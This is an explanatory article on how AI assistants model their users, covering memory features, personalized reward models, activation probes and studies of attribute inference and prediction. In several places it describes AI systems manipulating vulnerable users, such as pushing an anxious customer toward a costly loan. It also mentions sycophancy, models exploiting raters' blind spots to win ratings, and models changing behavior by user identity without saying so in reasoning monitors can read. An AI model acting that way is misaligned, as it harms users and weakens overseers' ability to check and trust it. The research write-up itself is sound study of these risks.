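# User modeling in AI systems: personalization, manipulation, and whether to measure and limit it

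## What is user modeling, and why can the same knowledge help or harm a person?

User modeling is the process by which a computer system builds a user model, which is everything the system has stored or inferred about a particular person using it. Some user models are written profiles, such as the list of facts a chatbot keeps from one conversation to the next. Others exist only as activations, the temporary numerical patterns inside a neural network while it processes the person's messages. *User Modeling and User Profiling* (Purificato, Boratto and De Luca, 2024) compares decades of definitions and defines a user model as a structured representation of someone's preferences, needs, behaviors and demographic details, which a system uses to adapt to that person.

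Purificato and colleagues trace user modeling to the late 1970s, when the computer scientist Elaine Rich's work led to Grundy, a program that acted as a librarian. Grundy assigned each reader to stereotypes, sets of characteristics that tend to go together, and suggested novels to match. By the end of the 1990s, online shops were tailoring offers to each customer's browsing and purchases. Early systems often relied on questionnaires, but people found the forms tedious or did not want to disclose so much, so designers turned to observing behavior. AI assistants have richer material because people write to them in full sentences about their jobs, health and families.

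Attribute inference means working out a fact that a person has not stated, such as income or illness, from what they wrote or did. *User Modeling in Model-Driven Engineering* (2024) contrasts attributes that stay the same during a session, such as age, with those a system may have to update continuously, such as mood. Memory is the product feature that carries information about a user into later conversations. The depth of user modeling is how many facts about a person a system can infer, how accurately, and how much those facts improve its prediction of what the person will choose. Many of the useful facts concern what the person believes, wants or intends, and the ability to represent these is known as theory of mind.

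A preference is the option someone favors over the alternatives. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut et al., 2024) separates preferences from views, which are opinions and beliefs about a subject. For example, liking an assertive tone is a preference, and doubting that humans cause climate change is a view. Personalization, which means changing a system's output based on a user model, can act on either. An assistant that adapts to the preference changes its tone, but adapting to the view may lead it to stop showing the user evidence that humans cause climate change.

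A vulnerability is a state or trait that makes a person easier to influence against their own interests, such as distress or lack of money. (In computer security, the same word means a flaw in software.) El-Sayed and colleagues list age, mental health, personality, knowledge of the subject and the timing of the message among the things that affect how open someone is to persuasion. The same person can be easier to pressure at midnight than at noon.

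### One inference, two uses

Suppose a woman writes to the assistant in her banking app at one in the morning. She asks when a pending payment will clear, whether the overdraft fee can apply twice, and what happens if her rent goes out first. She never says she is anxious or short of money, but the assistant can infer both.

It could then suggest an account plan with a lower monthly charge and no overdraft fee, and calmly explain how to move the date of the rent payment. It could also offer her an expensive loan, available in two minutes, and remind her what could happen if her rent is late. Both replies depend on the same two inferences. Her lack of money makes the cheaper plan relevant and also makes her a likely buyer of the loan. Her anxiety is a reason to be brief and reassuring, but the system could also use it to frighten her into borrowing.

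According to *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026), a system that remembers a user's preferred tone or format may give better help, but the same memory mechanism becomes a problem when the system uses it to infer vulnerabilities or emotional dependence in order to keep people engaged without their knowing.

### The structure in notation

*The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2024) expresses personalization as a small change to the formula for a language model. An ordinary model produces text one word at a time, and the probability of the next word, w_t, depends on the words before it, which is written p(w_t | w_<t). In a personalized model, the probability also depends on the user, U, so the formula becomes p(w_t | w_<t, U).

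This formula does not include the purpose of the reply. To add it, let x be the person's messages, z the person's traits and current state, y a possible reply and g a goal. An idealized assistant then does two things:

1. It estimates the traits from the messages: p(z | x).
2. It picks the reply y with the highest expected score, which is the sum over all z of p(z | x) × u(y, z, g), where u measures how well reply y serves goal g with a person like z.

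The goal appears only in the second step. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the cheaper plan gains the customer 10 points if she is short of money and loses her 2 if she is not, because she gives up features she uses. Suppose also that the hard-sold loan gains the lender 10 points if she is short of money and loses the lender 2 if she is not, because the pitch annoys her. A neutral answer scores 0 for both. If one customer in ten is short of money and the system knows only that, offering the plan or pushing the loan has an expected score of 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.8, so the neutral answer is better. If her questions raise the probability to 0.7, the expected score of either becomes 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 2 = 6.4, so the better estimate makes it worthwhile to help her and equally worthwhile to exploit her.

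The goal may be the user's own, or it may belong to the operator, the business that deploys a model to its customers and writes the model's standing instructions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a large expert review, notes that many companies have begun to place sponsored content in AI chats or to use AI sales agents. The goal may also belong to an attacker. The same review reproduces a phishing email that a model composed from an AI-written profile of the target. Or the goal may be the model's own, as in scenarios where an AI system manipulates people to escape their oversight.

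In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had 1,035 participants each choose an everyday question, fill in a questionnaire about their background, values and personality, and talk with OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers randomly and independently varied whether the model used this profile and whether it had a hidden incentive, which could be harmful or prosocial. One question came from a user who feels lonely. A model with an incentive to increase her dependence might cite her introversion and present itself as the only one she can turn to, while a model with a prosocial incentive might offer support that leaves her more independent.

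A language model does both steps, estimating and choosing, in one network with no visible line between them. The goal doesn't affect the estimate for a fixed set of messages, but it probably does over months of conversation, because replies influence what people write next. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) describes a user who keeps discussing conflicts with other people and an assistant that keeps agreeing. This sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy or good advice) encourages the user to return and disclose more.

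A system can also change the traits it models. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026), which favors learning individual preferences, warns that a system might gradually shift those preferences toward its own ends while appearing to serve them. Even an assistant that works only for the user has to decide what the user's goal is. Kirk and colleagues do not assume that personalization leads to results the user would endorse on reflection, particularly when the system learns from passive signals. The woman's banking app may correctly predict that she will accept the loan, but her acceptance is weak evidence that she would want it the next morning.

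### Persuasion, manipulation, deception and coercion

The most useful definitions here come from El-Sayed and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) later developed them for testing. Persuasion is influence that aims to change what a person believes or does, and that the person can at least in theory resist. It includes both honest argument and manipulation, but not coercion.

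| Form of influence | How it works | The loan case |
|---|---|---|
| Rational persuasion | Offers relevant facts, sound reasons or trustworthy evidence | The assistant sets out the interest, the total cost and the alternatives, and argues that the loan still suits her |
| Manipulation | Exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways that weaken a person's reasoning | It dwells on eviction until she is too frightened to compare offers |
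| Deception, a special case of manipulation | Causes a false belief | It tells her the offer ends tonight when it does not |
| Coercion | Uses threats or forcibly restricts the person's options | It threatens to freeze her account unless she signs |

Nudging changes how a choice is presented, for instance by preselecting the loan on a form. Exploitation means taking unfair advantage of someone's circumstances, and it doesn't require trickery. A lender who honestly explains an extortionate rate to a woman who can't borrow elsewhere may be exploiting her without manipulating her.

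Researchers disagree about what counts as manipulation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it as influence without the person's full awareness or understanding, and Shen and colleagues also treat hiddenness as a central feature. El-Sayed and colleagues' formal definition covers outputs that are likely to change someone's behavior, beliefs or preferences by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information, in ways likely to degrade the person's decision-making. The influence does not have to be hidden, so an open appeal to fear can count. This definition also does not require intent, whereas Akbulut and colleagues describe manipulation as deliberate. A definition without intent seems easier to apply to software, since an observer can examine a reply more readily than a motive.

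A single conversation often mixes the types. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a fitness coach who cites sound evidence about exercise and also shames a client about their body.

Personalization can serve both rational persuasion and manipulation. El-Sayed and colleagues find "little inherent process harm" in it and argue that fitting a rational argument to its listener can be a duty. For example, someone with a history of burnout should hear the reasons for taking a break that apply to burnout. The researchers do not count an argument as rational persuasion if it uses technical language the listener cannot follow, so honest persuasion requires some user model. But they add that personalization makes manipulation more effective, since a person prone to anxiety may be easier to sway with fear. The same holds for microtargeting, which means choosing or writing a persuasive message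 for an individual or small group based on data about them.

### Harm in the process and harm in the outcome

Process harm is the damage that manipulation does to a person's ability to reason and decide for themselves. Outcome harm is the damage that follows from what the person then believes or does, and either can occur without the other. If the assistant frightens the woman and she closes the app without borrowing, she suffers only process harm. If it gives her accurate facts and she takes a loan that later ruins her, she suffers only outcome harm. El-Sayed and colleagues give a similar example of outcome harm, in which an AI system uses good arguments to recommend a healthier diet and the person develops an eating disorder.

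How harm is defined affects what a rule can cover. Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, as Akbulut and colleagues summarize it, prohibits exploiting people's vulnerabilities only where this causes or is likely to cause significant harm. Their own definition treats manipulation as harmful even when it fails. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), Google DeepMind's public account of the same research, describes manipulation as tricking people into harmful choices, which ties the harm to the outcome again.

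Propensity, a proxy for process harm, is how often a model uses manipulative tactics. Akbulut and colleagues calculate it as the share of replies that contain at least one tactic from a fixed list, such as an appeal to guilt or false urgency. Efficacy, a proxy for outcome harm, is how often people who talk to the model change their beliefs or behavior, compared with people who received information without the model. Efficacy is a loose proxy because people may change their minds for good reasons, so the researchers call it persuasive efficacy. In their experiments, higher propensity did not reliably bring higher efficacy, so a test of one cannot replace a test of the other.

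### Dual-use capabilities and the places where a limit could apply

In AI safety, a dual-use capability is one that can serve both beneficial and dangerous ends. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) discusses abilities that could threaten public safety and might also help defend it. Skill at finding software flaws is a standard example, since it helps both the people who repair them and the people who break in. User modeling is also dual-use, which is awkward because its beneficial use is part of nearly every good answer an assistant gives.

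Developers manage some dual-use capabilities with capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a developer's safety framework requires extra safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by the evaluation nonprofit METR, describes the usual sequence. A company identifies a way a model could cause severe harm, specifies what abilities the model would need, and tests for them. If a model comes close to having them, the company strengthens its security and its controls on use, or halts deployment if it cannot. Most of these frameworks cover biological weapons and cyberattacks, but only a few cover manipulation. Tracking a capability means testing for it regularly and reporting the results, while capping it means refusing to build, deploy or use it beyond a set level.

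A cap on user modeling could limit at least three things: what the system infers about a person, what data it stores about them, or how it influences them.

A limit on inference restricts which traits z a system may estimate from the messages x. *Tailored to you* (2026) used a modest version in a personalization experiment, instructing the model to use what participants had stated about themselves and not to speculate further. In the banking case, such a limit would block both the loan pitch and the cheaper plan. It would have no effect once the woman wrote that she was broke and frightened.

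Limits on stored data govern what a system keeps, how long it keeps it and who can see it. *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* proposes letting users inspect, correct, delete or restrict the lasting information that shapes a system's behavior. Such controls protect against leaks and against a profile being built up over time. They offer little protection within a single conversation, because three questions about an overdraft may be enough for a system to model the user.

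A limit on influence applies to the reply y and the goal g. It would let the assistant notice that the woman is anxious but forbid it to use her anxiety to sell her a loan. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026), which concerns robots, makes the same distinction between how a system represents its users and how it uses personalized behavior to influence them. It considers influence acceptable when the influence serves the user's own goals, is transparent and allows informed refusal. This kind of limit targets the harm most directly and preserves the most help. However, someone must decide which replies are manipulative, and the profile stays intact for whoever obtains it next.

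## How does an AI assistant build up a picture of its user?

The assistant in the banking example had only three questions and the time of night to work from. Many assistants also use notes from earlier conversations, and training can teach a model how one person's preferences differ from another's. Researchers have found ways to read parts of the user model directly from a network's activations.

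### Inference within one conversation

A language model has no form to fill in about the user. The inference happens while the model works out its reply:

1. The software assembles a prompt, which contains the operator's instructions, any account details the software supplies, and the conversation so far.
2. The network turns this text into activations. Clues about the writer, such as a place name or a worry, affect the activations along with the question itself.
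3. The network uses the activations to calculate the probability of each possible next word, so the clues influence the reply even if the reply never mentions them.
4. The user's next message joins the prompt, and the estimate changes with it.

*Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a study from the research organization Transluce, gives an example. A user mentions the Eiffel Tower and later asks for the exchange rate with the US dollar. The model infers that the user is French and gives the rate against the euro. If the user had mentioned the Shibuya Crossing in Tokyo, the model would have answered for someone in Japan. The guess can be wrong, because tourists also mention the Eiffel Tower.

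AI assistants learn to model their users during training. A network first learns to predict the next word in text by a vast number of people, and it predicts better if it can infer what kind of person is writing. Developers then apply reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate replies and training makes highly rated replies more likely. Choi and colleagues argue that this naturally leads models to form user models, because replies that suit the rater get better ratings. A model can also use its knowledge of the rater to get ratings it doesn't deserve, for instance by exploiting gaps in what the rater can check. Choi and colleagues' rule of thumb is that personalization is probably legitimate if a fully informed user would endorse it.

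*Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) shows that models infer demographic traits from clues as indirect as names and occupations, and that these inferences follow stereotypes. Software can also supply clues. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues note in *User awareness in frontier models* that the coding tool Claude Code puts the email address of the user's Anthropic account into the prompt. When they gave Claude the names and professions of famous users, it recalled specific public achievements for 61–71% of them. Part of Claude's picture of a famous user therefore comes from its training data.

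### What memory features write down

An assistant starts each new conversation without its earlier picture of the user unless the product has a memory feature. This feature saves notes from one conversation and adds them to the prompt in later ones. The network itself doesn't change. It processes the notes as additional text and draws inferences from them as it would from anything the user had written.

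OpenAI launched memory in ChatGPT in April 2024 as a list of short notes, called saved memories. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a 2026 account of how the feature developed, the system wrote these notes during conversations and relied on strong cues, such as a user's instruction to remember an upcoming trip to Singapore.

Records from real accounts suggest that such instructions were rare. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analyzed data from 80 regular ChatGPT users, mostly in Europe and the United States, who requested their own records under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, and donated them to the researchers. The data contained 2,050 memory entries from 65 of the users. In the conversations where ChatGPT saved anything, it did so after about one message in eleven.

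To find out who had initiated each entry, the researchers searched the user's preceding message for terms such as "remember", "save" and "add to memory". Only 84 messages contained such a request, so the researchers concluded that the system had initiated the other 96% of entries. The search would have missed requests in unusual wording, so the system's true share may be a little lower.

OpenAI's GPT-4o then classified the contents and found personal data, as the GDPR defines it, in 28% of the entries. That definition is broad and includes names, which appeared in 41% of those entries. More sensitive "special category" data, such as health information, appeared in 7% of all entries, but 54% of participants had at least one such entry. OpenAI says it trained ChatGPT not to save sensitive information unless the user asks. The 28% figure is approximate because the researchers checked 100 entries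 by hand and agreed with GPT-4o on only 74% of the labels.

Psychological insights appeared in 52% of the entries, meaning that those entries described a mental state in one of seven categories from research on theory of mind. For this measure, the researchers' own labels matched GPT-4o's 93% of the time. Desires appeared in 73% of the psychological entries, emotions in 14% and beliefs in 11%. "Desires" covers ordinary preferences and goals, so many of these notes are probably things a user would want an assistant to know. Others are more intimate, such as one that recorded a fear of failure about career decisions and another that described someone who felt lonely despite having friends and family.

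Most entries stayed close to what the user had written. GPT-4o rated 77% as directly stated or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences, and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. When one participant wrote "Give me bands like Nirvana", ChatGPT saved a note that the user likes Nirvana. That is a reasonable guess, but ChatGPT stored it as a lasting fact about the person after a single request. Some entries received low ratings because they drew on files that participants had uploaded and GPT-4o could not see.

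Dash and colleagues also built a tool called Attribution Shield. Before the user sends a message, it predicts what ChatGPT might save, warns the user if the result would be sensitive, and suggests a more general wording. For example, it changes "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" into a question about strategies for quitting cannabis. The researchers adapted three open models for the tool, using data from only five participants. In a test on about 36 messages, GPT-4o rated at least 94% of the new versions as revealing less about the user. Two of the researchers judged the answers to be as useful as before in roughly nine cases out of ten. The test was small, and the method must work less well where good advice depends on the personal detail, as when someone asks about their own symptoms.

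### Memory in late 2026

Saved memories are now the legacy option in ChatGPT. The newer system uses a background process OpenAI calls dreaming, which goes through many past chats and writes a summary of the user. It updates the summary over time, so a note that the user is going to Singapore in July later says that they went. OpenAI tests whether replies use such facts correctly. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* reports that in these tests, factual recall rose from 67.9% in 2025 to 82.8% in 2026, and adherence to the user's preferences rose from 55.3% to 71.3%.

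The table below compares three assistants, drawing on OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* and Google vice president Woodward's launch post, *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* (2026).

| Assistant | Sources of information | Who decides what it keeps or uses | Sensitive subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Past chats, saved memories, custom instructions and, on some plans, files and connected apps such as Gmail | ChatGPT updates a summary in the background, and the user can correct it | They can enter memory if the user mentions them |
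| Claude | Chats, and tasks in Anthropic's Cowork product | Claude saves separate topics during a chat, with or without a request | Claude does not save them unless the user turns this on, and it never saves some, such as immigration status |
| Gemini | Gmail, Photos, YouTube and Search, if the user connects them | The user chooses the apps, and Gemini picks out what it needs for each request | Gemini aims not to make unprompted assumptions about them, but discusses them if asked |

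Claude's memory used to summarize conversations after they ended. Since August 2026, it has added topics during the conversation, according to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, so if a deadline changes in one conversation, the next one already has the new date. Memory is on by default for individual users. Google also lets Gemini use past chats, and in June 2026 it extended Personal Intelligence to spoken conversations, according to Android Authority's *Gemini Live just got more personal with a memory upgrade* (2026).

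Stored information affects a reply only if the system retrieves it. When a user asks about an earlier conversation, Claude searches the stored chats for relevant passages and adds them to the prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. ChatGPT searches the user's history for context only when this is likely to improve the answer. Woodward describes asking Gemini about tires for the family minivan. Gemini found photos of road trips to Oklahoma and suggested all-weather tires as one of the options, then read the license plate number from another photo.

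An assistant can retrieve the right records and still draw the wrong conclusion. Woodward warns that Gemini might infer from hundreds of photos of a man at a golf course that he loves golf, when he goes there because he loves his son. The user can correct the mistake once it shows up in a reply. It may be harder to catch beforehand, because the summary ChatGPT shows its users leaves out some of what memory can draw on, and the list of sources under a reply may also be incomplete.

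*Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (2025) describes a research system that goes further and learns from whatever is on the user's screen. It takes in screenshots and writes statements about the user's behavior, knowledge, beliefs and preferences, each with a level of confidence. As new screenshots come in, it retrieves related statements and revises them. The system could infer from stalled edits and a switch to reading related work that someone was struggling with a collaborator's comments on a draft, even if that person had told an assistant nothing.

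### Training on individual preferences

Memory changes the prompt, whereas training changes the network. In the usual method, a person sees two replies to the same prompt and picks one. From many such choices, developers train a reward model, a program that gives each reply a score r, and then train the assistant to produce replies with high scores. The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula for paired comparisons. With a term u for the user, it becomes:

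P(y1 preferred to y2 | u) = σ(r(x, y1, u) − r(x, y2, u))

Here x is the prompt, and y1 and y2 are the two replies. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any difference between scores into a probability, which is 0.5 when the scores are equal. The ordinary version leaves out u, so it gives a reply the same score for everybody.

A personalized reward model can represent the user with a written profile, a group label or an embedding, which is a list of numbers that summarizes a person. Google Research's *USER-LLM*, from 2024, compresses a record of someone's past activity into an embedding and gives it to a language model alongside the text. USER-LLM learns from behavior rather than from choices between replies, but a personalized reward model could use the same kind of embedding.

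Suppose 60% of users prefer a short answer to a long one with probability 0.9, and the other 40% do so with probability 0.2. A reward model without u learns only the average, which is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62. It scores short answers ln(0.62/0.38) ≈ 0.49 higher than long ones. An assistant that always picks the higher score will therefore always answer briefly, which matches the user's preference 62% of the time.

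With the user term, the short answer scores about 2.2 higher for the first group and about 1.4 lower for the second. The assistant now gives the second group long answers, which they prefer with probability 0.8. The overall rate becomes 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.86. All of the improvement goes to the minority, who now get the style they prefer 80% of the time instead of 20%.

The assistant still has to work out which group a new user belongs to. Before the user makes any choices, the probability that they belong to the first group is 60%. If they pick a short answer once, this rises to 0.54/0.62, or about 87%. If they pick a long one, it falls to 0.06/0.38, or about 16%. A single choice is therefore quite informative in this example, although real preferences are rarely so neatly divided.

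Poor guesses can make adapting worse than treating everyone alike. Suppose the assistant identifies a user's group correctly with probability q, which is the same for every group, and always acts on its guess. It then gives the preferred style with probability 0.14 + 0.72q, which is higher than the 0.62 from treating everyone alike only if q is above two-thirds.

The formula depends only on the difference between the two scores, so anything u adds equally to both cancels out. The comparisons therefore show which reply a person would pick, but not whether either would do them any good.

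### Reading the user model from activations

Researchers can read a written profile directly, but activations are long lists of numbers. To interpret them, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that takes another network's activations as input. For example, they might collect conversations with users whose level of education they know, record the activations h, and find weights w and a constant b such that σ(w·h + b) predicts whether each user went to university. If the probe also works on new conversations, the activations contain that information.

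The network might still not use it. To find out, researchers can change the activations from h to h + αd, where the direction d points from one value of the trait toward another and α sets the strength of the change. If the replies then change as they would for a different user, the network relies on something along that direction.

In *What Kind of User Are You?* (2025), Chen, Wu and colleagues found directions of this kind in several open-weight chatbots, whose internal numbers anyone can download. In 2024, the group had built a dashboard that sat beside the chat window and showed the age, gender, education and socioeconomic status the chatbot had inferred, updating them as the conversation went on. Users could change a value, and the chatbot adapted its replies. The group built the dashboard partly because a chatbot may give worse answers to users who seem less educated, without those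 users noticing.

*What gives you away*, a blog post that replicates these probes, shows that the estimate can depend heavily on its starting point. For a neutral message, the probe gave a 0.94 probability that the writer was male. Mentioning that the writer was a "dad of three" raised this to 0.996, while "mum of three" lowered it only to 0.50. The two phrases had equally strong effects in opposite directions, but the estimate started so far toward male that "mum" was not enough to make female the more likely reading.

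A reading like this could come from the probe's training data as well as from the chatbot. A probe trained on facts about users also learns to predict those facts, which may differ from what the chatbot has inferred and bases its replies on. Choi and colleagues therefore trained probes on what they call revealed beliefs. They asked the model questions such as where to renew a driver's license and took the country in its answer as the nationality it had inferred.

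They then trained a decoder, a copy of the language model that receives another copy's activations and answers questions about them in ordinary English. The dashboard needed a separate probe for each trait, but a decoder can answer questions about traits that were not in its training data. On real conversations, the decoder for a small Llama model identified the user's gender correctly 61% of the time, compared with 56% when the researchers asked the model directly. It matched the model's revealed belief about the user's gender more often, 73% of the time. Asking was much less reliable with a larger Llama model, probably because that model was more reluctant to name a user's gender. Its answers were correct 26% of the time for an open question and 6% for multiple choice, compared with 47% for the decoder.

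The newest of these methods makes the user model easier to edit. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, worked with three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and 13 traits, including income, political orientation and emotional state. The method has four steps:

1. A model reads a conversation and answers multiple-choice questions about the user, which gives a probability for each possible answer.
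2. A small trainable component compresses the model's activations into 128 numbers.
3. A second copy of the model, which has not seen the conversation, receives only those numbers and answers the same questions.
4. Training adjusts the component until the second copy's answers match the first copy's as closely as possible.

The 128 numbers serve as a compact user model. In a Llama model, editing them changed the inferred trait in 78% of attempts, compared with 21% when the researchers edited the full activations. In one example, lowering the inferred income from middle to low made the travel suggestions cheaper. But the edits also changed the other traits 37% of the time on average. Editing the user's inferred intentions also affected how often the model refused requests.

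Holmov and colleagues also tested probes trained on artificial prompts in which the user all but states a trait. On a scale where 1 is perfect, these probes scored 0.98 or higher on similar prompts but only about 0.4 on natural conversations, where probes trained on natural conversations scored about 0.7. The natural test used the model's own guesses about its users as the correct answers, so the result does not show how well either kind of probe would identify real people's traits. It still casts doubt on earlier research that relied on artificial clues.

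When the researchers averaged the compact user models, the typical user was male, European, middle-income and apolitical in all three AI models, although with low confidence on each trait. The AI models also represented differences between users in similar ways. After a simple rotation, the researchers could insert a user model from one AI model into another. The second model then switched to the first's inference about a trait in 53–54% of the cases where the two had disagreed, compared with 30% for a random rotation.

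Outside researchers usually cannot see the activations of the leading commercial models, so they look for signs of a user model in behavior. Zhong and colleagues gave Claude 280 different user identities and compared its answers on tasks unrelated to the user's identity. Claude's reported confidence that it would follow through on its own decisions was 1.4 percentage points lower on average when the user was a well-known AI figure, and 5 points lower when the user was Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character. In 22 of 24 models from several companies, reported confidence was lower for Askell than for an ordinary person, and the difference was statistically significant in 16.

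The models seldom mentioned the user's identity in their written reasoning. In the main experiments with Claude, an automated judge found such a mention in 118 of 14,066 cases, although it could read only summaries of these models' reasoning. Older models mentioned the user far more often, and Gemini 3.5 Flash was the only recent model that still did so in most cases. A developer who monitors the written reasoning of the latest GPT and Claude models would miss nearly all of these shifts.

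## How well can models infer what a person is like, wants and believes?

A model can form a detailed picture of its user and still be wrong. To measure how often it is right, researchers have to test it on people whose traits, answers or beliefs they already know. They also need a baseline, the score a cruder method would get on the same people. Baselines matter because a program that predicts the most popular answer to a survey question for everyone will often be right without using any information about the individuals.

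### Facts people did not state

Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, conducted the first comprehensive study of how well language models infer personal attributes from text. They gave models people's Reddit comments and asked for facts such as the writer's location or income. An adapted version of their prompt, reproduced in *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026), instructs the model to act as an expert investigator, reason through the comments step by step and give its three best guesses. Staab and colleagues concluded that anonymizing the text did little to prevent the inferences. They also studied chatbots that draw out personal information through seemingly harmless questions.

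*When Ads Become Profiles* (2025) later applied the method to advertisements. It shows that off-the-shelf models can infer a person's private attributes from the ads they were shown, because advertisers had reasons for choosing that person.

People write differently to a chatbot than they do in public Reddit comments. The best recent test on real chatbot logs is *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026). It used the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan who had donated their data and reported their age, gender and country. The researchers first removed every message that a classifier flagged as stating the user's age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity. Llama 3.3, an open-weight model from Meta, then guessed the users' traits from the remaining messages.

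The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of people given a label who belong to that group) and recall (the share of people in the group who get the label). A perfect score is 1.

| Trait | Always guessing the largest group | Standard machine-learning classifier | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| Gender | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Age bracket | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

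Llama beat both baselines on country and gender. When it settled on the right answer, it usually did so within the first 5% of the person's history. Country was partly easy to infer because Brazilians tend to write in Portuguese. Llama barely improved on the ordinary classifier for age.

Accuracy varied widely between groups of users. Llama recognized 89% of the men but only 50% of the women. It placed 53% of the Pakistani users in Pakistan and identified none of the 59 users aged 45 or over. To see why, Zaman and Garimella read 600 of Llama's explanations for its guesses and found four stereotypes. Llama associated technical subjects with men, technical skill with Westerners, fluent English with Americans and up-to-date interests with youth. When it named a country outside the four in the study, it chose the United States or the United Kingdom in 113 of 124 cases. Llama is therefore likely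 to get both the gender and the country of a Pakistani woman who writes software wrong, while it will probably identify a young Indian man with the same job.

Removing what people say outright about themselves leaves most of the evidence in place. In the unfiltered histories, 34.5% of 1.24 million messages contained personal information, but only 1.5% of those messages stated an age and 0.3% a gender. A quarter concerned work or education. The experiment shows that a data set without explicit statements can still reveal information about the people who wrote it. It does not show how much the filter helped, because the researchers tested Llama 3.3 only on filtered histories. A stronger model might recover more.

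Zaman and Garimella also had Google Search and YouTube histories for 212 of the Indian users. ChatGPT conversations gave better guesses about age, education and voting preference, and searches about gender, religion and income. Llama's best score was only 0.62 for income and 0.52 for voting preference. It scored 0.88 for gender from ChatGPT histories, but answering "male" every time would have scored about 0.74, because 174 of the 212 users were men.

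Health is harder to study with real logs, because researchers would have to collect people's diagnoses along with their conversations. In *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026) used simulated users instead. They drew 240 profiles from a US national health survey and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 play each person in a chat about their troubles. They instructed Claude to treat personal details as private and to stay vague about anything too sensitive. A separate model then read each conversation and tried to recover 21 attributes, including depression severity, medication use, education and occupation.

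Between 33% and 41% of each profile was recoverable. When the model inferred an attribute, its first guess was right 76.5% of the time, and one of its three guesses was right 94.3% of the time. Three guesses make a correct answer much easier for an attribute such as sex, which has few possible values. All but one of the conversations exposed at least one sensitive mental health attribute, and 45% exposed all six that the researchers counted as most sensitive. Users who were calmer or had short conversations were not noticeably safer.

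Overall, the simulated users revealed about as much as people do in real counseling transcripts. But each one was a language model with the full profile in its prompt, so it may have given away facts in ways a real person would not.

### Answers to questions nobody has asked yet

Age and country are useful to an assistant or a manipulator only if they help predict what the person will think or choose. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) tested such predictions on 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewer spoke with each for about two hours about their life story and views on society. The participants then answered survey questions and played games for money, and repeated both two weeks later. A language model received each participant's interview transcript and had to answer as that person would.

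The first version of the study, from 2024, reported that the simulations were 85% as accurate as the participants' own second attempt. Even a weak method can score well on this scale. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) says another version of the study reported 83% for simulations based on interviews and 74% for those based on demographic facts alone.

In the current version (2026), Park and colleagues use Claude Opus 5.5 and report plain accuracy on 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. They removed questions that overlapped too closely with the interview and withheld each person's answer to the question Claude had to predict.

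| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer for everyone | 59.3% |
| Claude with demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Claude with the interview | 69.4% |
| Claude with the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| An open-weight model trained on other participants' answers, with the same information | 75.2% |
| The participants themselves, two weeks later | 79.5% |

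Predictions based on demographic facts were only about one point more accurate than always guessing the most common answer. Using the interview and survey together closed two-thirds of the gap between the accuracy of that guess and the participants' own consistency. It also raised the correlation between predicted and actual scores on five broad personality traits to 0.86, from 0.73 with demographics. The correlation for the participants' own retest was 0.95.

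Park and colleagues also checked whether Claude was predicting the individual or a demographic stereotype. They compared its answers with the real participant's and with those of a simulation given only the participant's age, gender, race, ideology and party. When Claude worked from a short self-description, its answers agreed more with the simulation than with the participant, by 15.6 percentage points. When it had the interview and survey, they agreed more with the participant, but only by 3.6 points.

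For about one question in ten, participants had already stated the answer in the interview while talking about something else. For another four in ten, the interview gave Claude some basis for inferring the answer. For example, a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work.

Much less than two hours of talk gave nearly the same accuracy. Randomly removing 80% of each transcript left about 1,300 words per person on average, and accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. Many people write that much to an assistant within a few days, though seldom in reply to questions about their whole life.

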